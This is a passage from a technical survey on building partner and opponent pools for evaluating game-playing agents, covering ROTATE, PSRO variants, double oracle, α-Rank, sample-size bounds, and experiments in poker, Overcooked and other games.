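A minimum coverage set doesn't depend on the agent under test, whereas ROTATE (Rahman, Cui, Stone and others) searches for the weaknesses of one particular agent. It trains a partner with which the agent has high regret, along with a best response to that partner, which shows how well an agent could do with it. It then trains the agent with partners drawn uniformly from all those found so far, and repeats both steps.

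To avoid partners like Y in the small game, Wang and colleagues add a competence term to the partner's objective:

regret of the agent + λ × (partner's payoff with its best response)

They prove that a partner that maximises this objective earns at least (λ × R_max + R_min)/(λ + 1) with its best response. R_max is the most that any partner can earn with its best response, and R_min is the least that the agent can earn with any partner. If these are 10 and 0, setting λ to 4 guarantees at least 8. In the small game, X scores 5λ and Y scores 1 − p + λ, so any λ above 1/4 selects X. But the agent has no regret with X, so X wouldn't reveal a weakness. λ therefore has to balance the two aims. In one kitchen layout, intermediate values produced the agents that did best with new partners.

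A partner can also satisfy the competence term and still sabotage the agent under test, by working well in every state that its own best response reaches and becoming useless in states that only the agent under test reaches. ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from states reached in play with the best response and in play with the agent under test.

Wang and colleagues checked this in a five-round game in which either player can sabotage the match, ending it with a penalty of 1 for the team. When they measured regret only from the start of the match and used no competence term, the partner was almost certain to choose sabotage in over a third of the game's 341 non-terminal states. With ROTATE's objective, the probability was near zero in all of them. When they added the competence term with λ = 5 to the start-only version, the average sabotage probability was still 0.21.

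They also trained agents on six cooperative tasks and paired them with 9 to 13 new partners per task, some hand-written and some trained with other methods. Among the comparison methods, Minimax Return trains against partners that minimise the agent's payoff, and COLE builds its partners through an empirical game. In the table, the foraging averages are percentages of food eaten, and the other averages are kitchen scores. The worst results are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the estimated best possible result with that partner.

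| Task | Average: ROTATE | Average: COLE | Average: Minimax Return | Worst: ROTATE | Worst: COLE | Worst: Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 89.5 | 82.5 | 19.0 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 127.1 | 107.9 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 172.7 | 258.6 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 50.0 | 64.6 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
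| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 101.6 | 77.9 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 77.7 | 36.3 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Minimax Return does worst where the task requires help from the partner, as in foraging and Forced Coordination. It beats the other methods in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has everything needed to work alone. CoMeDi, which trains partners to follow different conventions, was the closest competitor to ROTATE on several tasks and scored 103.5 in Forced Coordination. COLE scored lower, but it is only one way of using an empirical game, and other such methods might not fall behind.

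These scores measure how well the partners work for training, which is only indirect evidence that they would make a good test. Inspecting the partners gives more direct evidence. For Counter Circuit, Wang and colleagues grouped the partners by 63 behavioural features and identified six conventions, such as passing onions across the counter, receiving them for cooking, and completing the whole task alone. They saw no blocking or hoarding. But in foraging, two partners had collapsed and scored zero even with their own best responses, so an evaluator should check competence before using such a pool.

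Rahman and colleagues do not rule out saboteurs in principle, because real teammates might behave that way, whereas Wang and colleagues assume that an agent's partners will act in good faith. An evaluator who expects unreliable partners can add a few saboteurs by hand and report those results separately, so that they don't dominate the average.

*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes a newer method that keeps no pool. It generates partners during training and selects those the agent can learn from. The paper reports better results than methods with and without partner populations, in foraging and two versions of Overcooked. An evaluator would still have to save some of these partners to give a second agent the same test.

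ROTATE's partners raise a related problem because they target the agent they were trained against. To compare two agents fairly, an evaluator could run the search against each and test both on the combined pool. Even then, some regret is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a game in which two agents must pick different objects at the same moment. If one possible partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, an agent that can't tell them apart in advance can't succeed every time with both.

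Regret is also a questionable way to find an agent's weaknesses when the partners don't share a payoff. In the ten-round dilemma, Tit for Tat has a regret of 1 with Always Defect and 10 with Always Cooperate, because it could have earned 30 from Always Cooperate by defecting every round. Searching the three policies for the partner that gives Tit for Tat the most regret would therefore select Always Cooperate, and Tit for Tat's failure to exploit it would count as its greatest weakness.

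## Proven limits on rounds, samples and payoff tables

The convergence proofs for double oracle, joint PSRO and the α-Rank version of PSRO assume that the loop runs to its end, that the oracle always finds the best response, and that the payoff table is exact and complete. In practice, a pool can lack partners or have the wrong weights because the evaluator stops the loop early, the oracle misses a better response, the payoffs are averages over too few episodes, or the table has too many combinations to simulate. Most proofs about these problems are stated in numbers of policies, so coverage in this section means the share of a game's policies that the pool contains.

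### Stopping the loop early

Zhang and Sandholm use what they call the bigger-number game to prove that double oracle can need exponentially many rounds. Two players each name a whole number up to some limit. If the numbers are equal, both players score 0. Otherwise the player with the higher number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the number is exactly one higher. The only equilibrium is for both players to name the highest number allowed, so each player needs just one policy.

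Suppose both pools start with 0. The best response is 1, which wins 2 points, while any higher number wins only 1 point. Once 1 is in the pools, it gets all the weight, and the best response becomes 2. A best response is never more than one above the highest number in the pools, so each round raises that number by at most one.

Players can name a number in binary through a series of yes-or-no choices. Twenty choices allow 2^20 = 1,048,576 numbers, and the loop needs 1,048,575 rounds to get from 0 to the highest number. Random starting policies help only a little, because both start in the lower half with probability 1/4, and the loop then needs at least 524,288 rounds.

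In this game, exploitability stays at 2 until the top number enters the pool, so a run that stops earlier does not reduce it at all. After 100 rounds, the pool contains the numbers from 0 to 100, about 0.01 per cent of the policies. An agent that always names 1,000 would beat all of these partners, although it loses to 99.9 per cent of the policies. But if the evaluator adds this agent to the pool and gives it all the weight, the oracle returns 1,001, which beats it, in the next round. Finding a weakness in one agent can therefore take far fewer rounds than finding the equilibrium.

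In matching pennies, by contrast, a small pool can be enough for a mixture that is almost impossible to exploit. In Zhang and Sandholm's version, one player picks a string of bits, the other tries to guess it, and the winner takes 1 point from the loser. With 20 bits, an exact equilibrium needs all 1,048,576 strings. After about 2t rounds, however, both pools contain the same t strings, and neither player can gain more than 2/t points by leaving the equilibrium mixture of those strings. After about 200 rounds, each pool contains 100 strings, again about 0.01 per cent of the total, and neither player can gain more than 0.02 points.

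These are worst cases, and some of the other lower bounds depend on how the algorithm breaks ties. If the higher number always wins exactly 1 point, every higher number is a best response. An oracle that returns the lowest of them still needs about a million rounds to go from 0 to the top number, whereas one that returns the highest needs only one. Zhang and Sandholm's proof for zero-sum games in which players see the full state and each state has only one possible history assumes the worst choice of starting policies, equilibria and best responses.

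They also report that double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to reach strong play, even in games with too many states to list. One possible reason is that many benchmark games seem to have small sets of effective strategies, as *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) points out. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives an example from poker. A player with the weakest hand who faces a large bet always folds in equilibrium, so the algorithm can ignore everything that would follow a call. An evaluator might still want a partner who calls, to see how the agent plays the rest of the hand.

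In symmetric games with random payoffs, by contrast, an equilibrium uses about half of all the strategies, according to a result cited in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023). The general guarantee on how many policies must be added also remains weak. *CAP-DO* (2026) describes a method that learns which policies to start from, but its bound on additions is still the number of policies outside the starting pools. For the bigger-number game with one starting policy per player, that is 2,097,150.

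Using best responses more cleverly can't remove the problem entirely. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, studied algorithms that can look up payoffs and get exact best responses in a small fixed time. If each player has S policies, any such algorithm needs about √S steps in the worst case, even to roughly estimate the game's value. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is about 1,000 steps if a policy consists of 20 binary choices and a million if it consists of 40.

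### Variants with better bounds

Some variants have better bounds because they use the order of moves within a game. Sequence-form double oracle (2014) and extensive-form double oracle (XDO) need a number of rounds that is at most polynomial in the size of the game tree. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows how many policies PSRO can need, using a game in which player 1 chooses one of two rock-paper-scissors tables and both players then play there. Each of player 2's policies specifies a move for each table, so there are nine. PSRO with exact best responses had to add all nine in 122 of 150 runs. With ten tables, player 2 would have 59,049 policies but only 30 moves to consider.

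XDO lets a player combine moves from different policies in its pool. If one policy always plays rock, another paper and a third scissors, player 2 already has every move at every table. Each round except the last adds at least one new move at some information state (everything a player has observed and done up to some point), so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of information states. This bound doesn't help in the bigger-number game, where a player has over a million information states because each one records the player's earlier choices.

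A method that needs few rounds can still need a lot of computation. Tang and colleagues point out that XDO halves the error it allows in its restricted game before each expansion. Its solver's error falls with the square root of the number of steps, so each halving can take four times as many steps, and 20 halvings can multiply the number by more than a trillion. Their variant, Periodic Double Oracle, checks for new responses at regular intervals, and its total computation is polynomial in the number of information states.

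The bound in *Virtual Double Oracle* depends on the size of the pool, not the size of the game. The method updates the weights in small steps as the pool grows. If the larger pool has k policies after T steps, the exploitability of the average strategies is at most proportional to √(k/T), provided the penalty for adding policies grows no faster than k. The paper's measurements support this condition. The bound covers only opponents from the final pool, so it doesn't limit how much a policy outside that pool could win.

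### How large a pool must be to escape cycles

Czarnecki and colleagues offer another reason why moderate pools can work. They compare a game's strategies to a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at middling skill.

In a simplified model, a game's strategies fall into layers. Each strategy beats everything in the layers below it, so cycles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a pool of fixed size and repeatedly replaces a member with a strategy that beats the whole pool. If one layer consists of rock, paper and scissors, a pool of one can cycle through them forever. If the pool contains all three, the next strategy must come from a higher layer, because nothing in their own layer beats all of them.

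A pool that starts among the weakest strategies is therefore certain to converge if it is at least as large as the widest layer. A pool with a member above the widest layer needs to be only as large as the highest layer it occupies. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that tic-tac-toe has a cycle of 47 strategies, so its widest layer in this model has at least 47. Their cycle in Go has at least 2^1000 strategies, so a pool that starts among the weakest cannot be made large enough for the guarantee to apply. They argue that far smaller pools are enough for Go programs because search or imitation of human play lets them start in the high, narrow layers.

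The experiments on pool size used payoff tables of about 1,000 agents per game. The pool began with the weakest agents, and each step replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the pool on average. Training with small pools cycled, but above a critical size it reached the best agents in almost all experiments. No pool size was enough in the Disc game, an artificial game built around cycles, while a pool of one was enough in a game where strength alone decides the result.

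These results concern the pool size needed to reach strong play, which is different from the size needed for testing. Starting from imitation or search saves rounds because the loop skips the middle skill levels, where styles of play vary most. An evaluator who expects the agent to meet ordinary players has to start the loop from weaker play or add such partners separately.

### When training finds no improvement

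The convergence guarantee still holds approximately when the oracle and the solver are both inexact. McAleer and colleagues prove that the final regret is at most the sum of the oracle's error and the solver's error. The evaluator can calculate the solver's error from the restricted game, but has no such figure for an oracle that uses deep reinforcement learning.

Suppose a partner in matching pennies always picks the same string of 20 bits, and the learner finds out only at the end whether its whole guess was right. A wrong guess scores −1 and the right one scores 1. Every wrong guess gets the same score, so the learner can't tell how close it was and can only try strings. If it tries 10,000 at random, it has a 99 per cent chance of missing the right one. If it misses, the measured improvement is zero, although the true best response would gain 2 points. The learner would need about 3.1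 million random tries for a 95 per cent chance of finding the right string.

A learner usually gets more hints than this in a real game, but a failed search still proves only that this learner found nothing better with this amount of training. Even with a complete description of the game and a fixed partner, finding an exact best response can be intractable if the player sees only part of the state. Zhang and Sandholm note that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

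An evaluator can check the oracle by giving it a partner with a known weakness. The agent that keeps playing W after seeing it once would work, since the best response to it wins 98 points. If the oracle doesn't find that response, its failure to improve on other mixtures is little evidence that no improvement exists. If it does, the evaluator has some reason to trust it on similar weaknesses, but still has no limit on its error.

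### How many episodes a payoff table needs

Noise in the table is easier to control, because an evaluator can calculate how many episodes are enough. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the evaluator averages N independent episodes. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average is wrong by ε or more:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

A two-player zero-sum table with 20 policies per player has 400 payoffs to estimate. The chance that at least one of them is wrong by ε or more is at most 400 times the limit for a single payoff. For 95 per cent confidence that every error is below 0.05, the evaluator needs

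400 × 2e^(−2N × 0.05²) ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln(16,000) / 0.005 ≈ 1,940

The whole table therefore takes about 775,000 episodes. Halving the error to 0.025 would quadruple this number. With 100 policies per player, the number of episodes per payoff rises only slightly, to about 2,580, but the table has 10,000 payoffs and takes almost 26 million episodes.

If no entry in the estimated table is off by more than ε, an equilibrium of that table has regret of at most 2ε in the true one. A player's expected payoff from any mixture is an average of table entries, so its estimate is also off by at most ε. Switching from the equilibrium strategy to another policy in the pool gains nothing in the estimated table. The true gain can be at most 2ε, because the estimate may be up to ε too high for the equilibrium strategy and up to ε too low for the other policy. With errors below 0.05, regret within the pool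 is at most 0.1. Tuyls and colleagues prove the 2ε bound for any number of players. The bound doesn't apply to policies outside the pool, and more episodes can't correct a simulator that misrepresents the situation.

Published tables often rest on far fewer episodes. Tuyls and colleagues examined three versions of the Go program AlphaGo using 63 to 133 games per pairing. They could guarantee errors below 0.15 with only 0.78 probability, and errors of that size allow a regret of up to 0.3 on a scale where a win is worth 1. They also analysed a Leduc poker table with three PSRO policies per player and 100 episodes per combination. Payoffs in this game range from −13 to 13, and the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the range. They would have needed 886,000 episodes per combination to keep errors below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

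That figure is higher than their conclusion requires. In the equilibrium they found, each player's policy beats its closest alternative by at least 0.45, so it would still be an equilibrium if every entry were off by up to about 0.22. By the same formula, about 46,000 episodes per combination would be enough for that accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it uses only the range of payoffs and doesn't account for how rarely the extremes occur.

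### Small regret does not make weights stable

Low regret is not enough for an evaluator who uses the equilibrium as test weights. Consider a zero-sum table with two policies, in which A earns e against B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | e |
| B | −e | 0 |

The equilibrium puts all the weight on A if e is positive and all of it on B if e is negative, however small e is. When e is 0.001, no mixture has a regret above 0.001, so even the wrong weights are almost an equilibrium. But if an agent under test earns 0.9 against A and 0.1 against B, its score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when noise turns e from positive to negative.

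If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, an evaluator needs about 740 episodes to determine the sign with 95 per cent confidence when e is 0.1, and about 7.4 million when e is 0.001. An error of at most ε in each payoff changes the agent's average by at most ε if the weights are fixed in advance, but can move it across most of its range if the weights are computed from the table. An evaluator who uses computed weights can repeat the calculation on resampled episodes and report how much the weights vary.

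### Near-ties in α-Rank

α-Rank has the same difficulty in more places, because it compares many pairs of combinations. With infinite α, only the direction of each comparison matters. Rowland and colleagues calculate how many episodes are enough to get every direction right. Suppose payoffs lie between −M and M, and any switch by a single player changes its payoff by at least Δ. With C combinations and n players, the weights are exactly right with probability 1 − δ if the number of episodes per combination satisfies

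N > 8M² × ln(2Cn/δ) / Δ²

For two players with ten policies each, payoffs between −1 and 1 and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 7,200 episodes per combination when Δ is 0.1, 719,000 when Δ is 0.01 and 72 million when Δ is 0.001. The closest comparison in the table determines how many episodes every combination needs.

No number of episodes can establish an exact tie. Rowland and colleagues exclude ties for this reason, but some ties affect the result. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual Tit for Tat loses all its weight only because Always Cooperate ties with Tit for Tat. If noise in the payoffs made Tit for Tat appear slightly better, mutual Tit for Tat would seem stable and keep some of the weight under infinite α.

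To save episodes, Rowland and colleagues propose simulating only the combinations that appear in unsettled comparisons. They tested this on ten agents that play simulated football, with 900 comparisons to settle and a limit of 100,000 episodes. The stricter versions of the method used all the episodes. When set to require very high confidence, these versions spent most of their episodes on a few combinations and got more of the other comparisons wrong than they did at lower confidence levels. Rowland and colleagues also show how to convert confidence intervals for the payoffs into a range for each weight, which an evaluator could report alongside the ranking.

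A finite α avoids abrupt changes at a tie, but the proven bound on the number of episodes is too large to be useful. For a population of 50, α = 0.1 and payoffs between −1 and 1, one factor in the formula alone is about ten billion. In experiments, reasonably accurate football and poker rankings needed far fewer episodes than the bound, on the order of 1,000 per combination. Lower values of α needed fewer episodes because they make the weights less sensitive to payoffs.

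### Tables too large to fill

If each of n players has K policies, the payoff table has K^n combinations. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of players using each policy matters, which leaves (n + K − 1)! / (n! × (K − 1)!) combinations. The following table assumes 20 policies per player. Its last column applies Hoeffding's inequality to the full payoff table, with a separate payoff for each player, errors below 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence.

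| Players | Combinations | Combinations if players are interchangeable | Episodes for the full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 210 | 830,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1,540 | 22 million |
| 4 | 160,000 | 8,855 | 546 million |
| 6 | 64 million | 177,100 | 300 billion |

At 1,000 episodes per second, the six-player table would take more than nine years. With interchangeable players it would take about a week.

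*Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) reports a lower bound for two-player games with k policies per player. If every policy with positive weight must be within 1/(3k) of a best response, any method must look up at least a constant fraction of the k² payoff table entries. Skipping entries therefore saves at most a constant factor over filling the table.

The limits are stricter in games with many players. Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proves that the number of payoffs an algorithm must look up to find an approximate Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, even if the algorithm is randomized. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) states a later version of this limit, which holds however much computing time the algorithm has. A randomized algorithm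 can find an approximate correlated equilibrium from only polynomially many payoffs, which is a practical argument for correlated weights in games with many players. The exponential limit applies to games without known structure. If a game has a short description, polynomially many payoffs can be enough to find an approximate Nash equilibrium.

An evaluator who has already chosen the weights can score an agent without the table by drawing a fresh set of partners for each match. With payoffs between 0 and 1, about 740 matches put the agent's average within 0.05 of its true value with 95 per cent confidence, regardless of the number of players or the size of the pool. The average won't show which partners caused a low score, and 740 matches will leave out most of the 64 million combinations.

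## Experiments in games small enough to check

Proven limits describe worst cases, so they don't show how good a pool is after an ordinary run. Researchers can check this in games small enough for a program to compute the true best response to any mixture of policies. In Leduc poker and the even smaller Kuhn poker, it can do this by searching every line of play. Researchers also use matrix games with a few hundred strategies, where finding the best response takes only arithmetic.

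The true best response gives an exact figure for regret but doesn't measure coverage, which in this section means how many kinds of partner the pool contains. Some of the experiments below give evidence on whether regret and coverage improve together.

### Partners from another training run

Lanctot and colleagues used a simpler measure than regret in their laser-tag experiment, where independent learners did worse with partners from other training runs. They matched player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run, for 100 episodes per pairing, and called the resulting table a joint-policy correlation matrix. If D is the mean combined score of players from the same run and O is the mean for players from different runs, their measure is the proportional loss, (D − O)/D.

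| Map | Training | Partner from same run | Partner from another run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | Independent | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% |
| Smallest | Parallel PSRO | 28.2 | 26.6 | 5.5% |
| Middle | Independent | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% |
| Middle | Parallel PSRO | 27.0 | 23.5 | 13% |
| Largest | Independent | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Largest | Parallel PSRO | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |

(For the middle map, the paper prints losses of 62.5 and 8.2 per cent, which don't match its own scores.)

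On the largest map, players from parallel PSRO scored slightly less with familiar partners than independent learners did, but almost three times as much with unfamiliar ones. A few levels of response were enough for most of this gain. Switching from familiar to unfamiliar partners lowered the PSRO players' scores by 24.6 per cent with three levels, 15.6 per cent with five and 15.0 per cent with ten.

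The unfamiliar partners all came from the same training method, so the test shows whether players depend on habits that formed in one run. It doesn't show whether a pool is varied, because a method that produced the same policy every time would have no loss. The result gives an evaluator a reason to build a second pool with a different seed. If an agent's score changes a lot between the two pools, the first score partly reflected the habits of one training run.

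### Higher exploitability, but more won from fixed opponents

Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and its parallel version with neural fictitious self-play in Leduc poker. Neural fictitious self-play trains one network to respond and another to imitate the average of past responses. Exploitability fell faster at first under PSRO but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play eventually reached a lower value.

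The researchers suggest this is because PSRO mixes whole policies, choosing one at the start of each hand, whereas the averaging network can learn a separate mixture for each situation. Suppose only one policy in a PSRO mixture raises twice with a jack. A player who has done so must be following that policy for the rest of the hand. If the policy is deterministic, the player's next action never varies, although an equilibrium may require it to vary.

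PSRO did better against three fixed opponents. The first played at random. The second used the average strategy from 500 iterations of counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for computing poker equilibria, and the third always took that strategy's most probable action. Lanctot and colleagues suppose that training against a range of opponents taught PSRO's policies to recognise an opponent's flaws and adapt during the hand.

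Measuring exploitability alone would therefore have missed a strength of the PSRO pool. But three opponents, two of them closely related, are a narrow test. Winning more from them shows that the pool's policies are good at exploiting others, which is only indirect evidence that they differ enough from one another to be useful as test partners.

### Judging the pool, not one mixture

The exploitability figures for Leduc poker each describe one mixture of the pool's members. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* argues that researchers should instead judge the whole pool by its best mixture, the minimum-regret constrained profile. This profile is the combination of pool members with the lowest total regret in the full game, and adding a policy to the pool can never raise that regret. The PSRO survey by Bighashdel and colleagues points out that population exploitability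 is essentially the regret of this profile.

A three-strategy game from the paper shows why the choice of mixture matters. B beats A by 0.1 and C by 2, and C beats A by 3. Starting from A, both double oracle and fictitious play add C first, so they have the same pool. The usual practice is to score each method with its own weights:

| Weights on the pool of A and C | Regret per player |
|---|---|
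| Nash equilibrium (all on C) | 2.00 |
| Equal weights | 1.50 |
| Equal weights after fictitious play adds C again | 1.37 |
| Minimum-regret weights (41% A, 59% C) | 1.22 |

Fictitious play appears ahead, then appears to improve further when it adds a duplicate. Neither difference comes from the pool, which contains A and C throughout. The paper therefore recommends scoring every method with the same rule for choosing the mixture, whatever rule the method used in training.

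Measuring pools in different ways changed conclusions in larger games too. In a game with 100 strategies per player, fictitious play seemed better than double oracle for about the first thirty rounds, but only because the researchers used a different measure for each. In Kuhn poker, equal weights made fictitious play look worse than it was. It still had substantial regret after 100 rounds, although equilibrium weights showed that its pool already contained the important strategies. In Leduc poker, the solver that gave every policy a minimum weight seemed far better than double oracle, but the gap narrowed when the researchers measured both pools in the same way.

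Finding the minimum-regret profile takes a lot of computation because each candidate mixture needs its own best response. The researchers computed it for random pools from Kuhn poker. In five pools of five strategies each, the equilibria had total regrets between 0.39 and 0.78, while the best mixtures the researchers found had regrets between 0.19 and 0.40. An evaluator who looked only at the equilibrium would have considerably underrated most of these pools.

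When researchers can't compute exact best responses, they often pool the policies from all the methods they are comparing and look for the best response in that pool. The paper tested this in Leduc poker with three methods, three runs of each and 150 policies per run, which gave each player 1,350 policies. Fictitious play had the highest regret in the true game but low regret when best responses were limited to the pool, so the ranking of the methods changed. The paper suggests that policies trained against an even mixture of opponents are harder for the other methods' policies to exploit.

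### Training against something short of equilibrium

If a pool's equilibrium can have high regret in the full game, it may also be a poor mixture to train against. Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, tested an alternative called regularised replicator dynamics. The method starts with equal weights and repeatedly shifts weight towards policies that earn more than the current mixture. It stops once regret within the payoff table falls below a threshold, before the weights reach equilibrium.

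In Leduc poker, training against this mixture reduced regret faster than double oracle, fictitious play or the solver with a minimum weight, and it stayed ahead when the researchers scored every pool the same way. A threshold of 0.35 worked best. Performance fell when the threshold was too high or too low, but every threshold they compared with double oracle still beat it. The method also beat double oracle and fictitious play in Hex, Connect Four, reversed tic-tac-toe and four-by-four Go.

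Wang and Wellman explain the advantage with an example that has 1,000 strategies per player. The pool contains strategies 1 and 2. The relevant payoffs are:

| New strategy | Payoff against strategy 1 | Payoff against strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.199 |

Two players who both use strategy 1,000 earn 100 each, far more than any other outcome in the example pays. The mixture used for training decides whether the loop finds it:

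| Mixture used for training | Total regret in the full game | Strategy added |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all on strategy 1 (close to minimum regret) | 0.022 | 500 |
| Half on each | 0.1485 | 1,000 |
| All on strategy 2 (the pool's equilibrium) | 0.2 | 3 |

Against the even mixture, strategy 1,000 earns 0.102 on average and strategy 3 earns 0.1, so the loop jumps to the best outcome. Training against the equilibrium leads to strategy 3 and then through a long series of intermediate equilibria. The mixture closest to minimum regret is no better a target, because it barely changes when strategy 500 is added, so the next response is likely to be similar. In Wang and Wellman's Kuhn poker experiments, training against the minimum-regret profile was slightly faster than double oracle from three of four starting points, but it was slower in some other games.

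In this example, the slow route is better for building a pool of test partners, because it collects many strategies on its way to the equilibrium, while the regularised loop can reach the same equilibrium with only three strategies out of 1,000.

An evaluator could still use the stopping rule to weight a finished pool. In the pool of rock, paper, scissors and the losing move W, suppose the process stops when the two players' total regret is 0.2. Each player's regret equals the weight on W, so W keeps a weight of 0.1, the same as with a minimum weight at γ = 0.4. Ten copies of W would still have a total weight of 0.1, whereas with a minimum weight their total would grow with every copy. But copies of rock would distort the result, because the process starts from equal weights.

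### Paying the oracle to be different

A more direct way to get varied partners is to change what the oracle maximises:

payoff against the current mixture + λ × difference from the existing pool

The designer chooses λ and a measure of difference. One kind of measure compares payoff rows, which list what each policy earns against each opponent in the pool. Some methods reward a new row for its distance from the convex hull of the existing rows (the set of all their mixtures), and others reward it for increasing the volume that the rows span. The other kind of measure compares behaviour, that is, the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes there.

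With payoff rows, W can enter the pool. Its row against rock, paper and scissors is (−1, −1, −1), and the nearest mixture of existing rows is (0, 0, 0), the row for playing the three moves evenly. The squared distance between them is 3. If the bonus is λ times the squared distance, W scores 3λ − 1 and the moves already in the pool score 0, so the oracle returns W when λ is above 1/3.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, consider this kind of result a weakness. They prove that enlarging the hull of payoff rows is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability, and warn that it can encourage a player to lose on purpose to get an unusual row. W loses in this way, and it could not have lowered the pool's exploitability, which was already zero. But an evaluator's pool may need a partner that loses in a new way.

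Two policies can also have the same payoff row but differ in ways that matter. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat each earn 2.0 per round against themselves and each other. If the pool contains only Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat has the same row and gets no bonus, although it would retaliate against a defector. A measure of behaviour also fails to distinguish them if it covers only situations that arise in play with the current pool, because both policies cooperate in all of them.

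Yao and colleagues avoid this in principle by representing a policy through its own choices in every possible situation. They reward a new policy for its distance from the policy hull, the set of all mixtures of the pool's policies. Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat differ on this measure because they act differently after a defection. In practice, the method uses sampled situations to estimate the distance, so it can detect this difference only if the samples include a defection.

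They also prove that if pool A's hull contains pool B's, A's population exploitability is no higher than B's. In the abstract, they describe this as guaranteeing a better approximation to equilibrium, but under the proposition exploitability can stay the same, as it does when W is added to rock, paper and scissors.

### Whether lower exploitability means more kinds of partner

*Towards Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) combines a behaviour term with a payoff-row term in a version of PSRO that trains several responses in parallel. One of its test games is a good test of coverage because the places to explore are known. Each player picks a point on a plane with several evenly spaced peaks, and the best play stays near the peaks and uses all of them equally.

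| Method | Exploitability of the final mixture | Loss of the pool's best mixture to the strongest opponent tested |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PSRO | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| Parallel PSRO | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| Parallel PSRO with payoff-row term | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| Parallel PSRO with behaviour term | 41.1 | 12.6 |
| Parallel PSRO with both terms | 13.3 | 12.2 |

(All figures are multiplied by 100.)

Judging by the researchers' plots, the policies took the most varied paths across the plane when both terms were used. However, the exploitability of the pool's best mixture fell only from 12.5 with neither term to 12.2 with both, so the extra variety added very little strength in this game.

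The last column shows that the pool built with the behaviour term alone was about as good as the others. Its high exploitability came mostly from the weights on the policies. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose player 1's pool contains all three moves and player 2's contains only rock. In the equilibrium of this small table, player 1 plays paper, which scissors would beat. Half the measured exploitability then comes from player 1, even though player 1's pool is complete.

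In another test, which used a payoff table for 888 policies from the StarCraft program AlphaStar, the combined method reached the lowest exploitability of the methods compared. Yao and colleagues also report much lower exploitability than earlier methods achieved. These results are evidence that searching for different policies can help the loop find strong ones and lower exploitability in such games, but low exploitability doesn't show how varied the resulting pool is.

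A newer method by Zhang and colleagues trains candidate responses to many different mixtures of the pool. It then estimates population exploitability with each candidate added and keeps the one that lowers it most, along with a best response to the enlarged pool. With the same budget of training matches, this method came closer to equilibrium than existing PSRO variants. The rejected candidates may differ from anything in the pool, so an evaluator could save them as extra test partners. W wouldn't be among them, because it isn't a best response to any mixture.

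*Conflux-PSRO* (Huang, 2024) lowers exploitability partly by making better use of policies already in the pool. A routing policy chooses which of them acts at each decision, while training continues to improve them. This can produce a much stronger opponent that largely recombines existing behaviour.

In these experiments, exploitability is a poor measure of how many partner types a pool contains. It can stay level while variety grows, as on the plane with peaks, and it can fall to zero when the pool has very few policies, as in the example with 1,000 strategies. A direct test would list the kinds of policy in advance, such as one for each peak, and count how many each pool contains.

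### Cheaper loops, and what they leave out

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reduces the number of training matches PSRO needs. Standard PSRO plays a separate set of matches to train each player's new response. The paper's method records one set of matches between the players' current mixtures and trains every player's response from it. With two players, 100 rounds and 10,000 matches per set, this reduces the total from 2 million matches to 1 million.

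The simplest version matched PSRO closely in Kuhn poker but stalled at higher exploitability in Leduc poker. The recorded matches include only situations that the current mixtures reach, so they give the oracle little or no information about the rest of the game. This also affects coverage, because a partner that leads play into unfamiliar situations is especially hard to learn from such data.

In the most successful remedy, each player follows its unfinished new response about half the time during the recorded matches. In Leduc poker, this was nearly as accurate as standard PSRO with half the training matches. Returning to separate training every tenth round closed the remaining gap, using about 1.1 million matches in total. These results, averaged over three random seeds, matter more than the accompanying theorem, which limits the final regret to ε + 2Rδ, where ε is the oracle's error,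 R is the range of payoffs and δ is the share of exploratory play. At δ = 0.5, the second term equals the full payoff range, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

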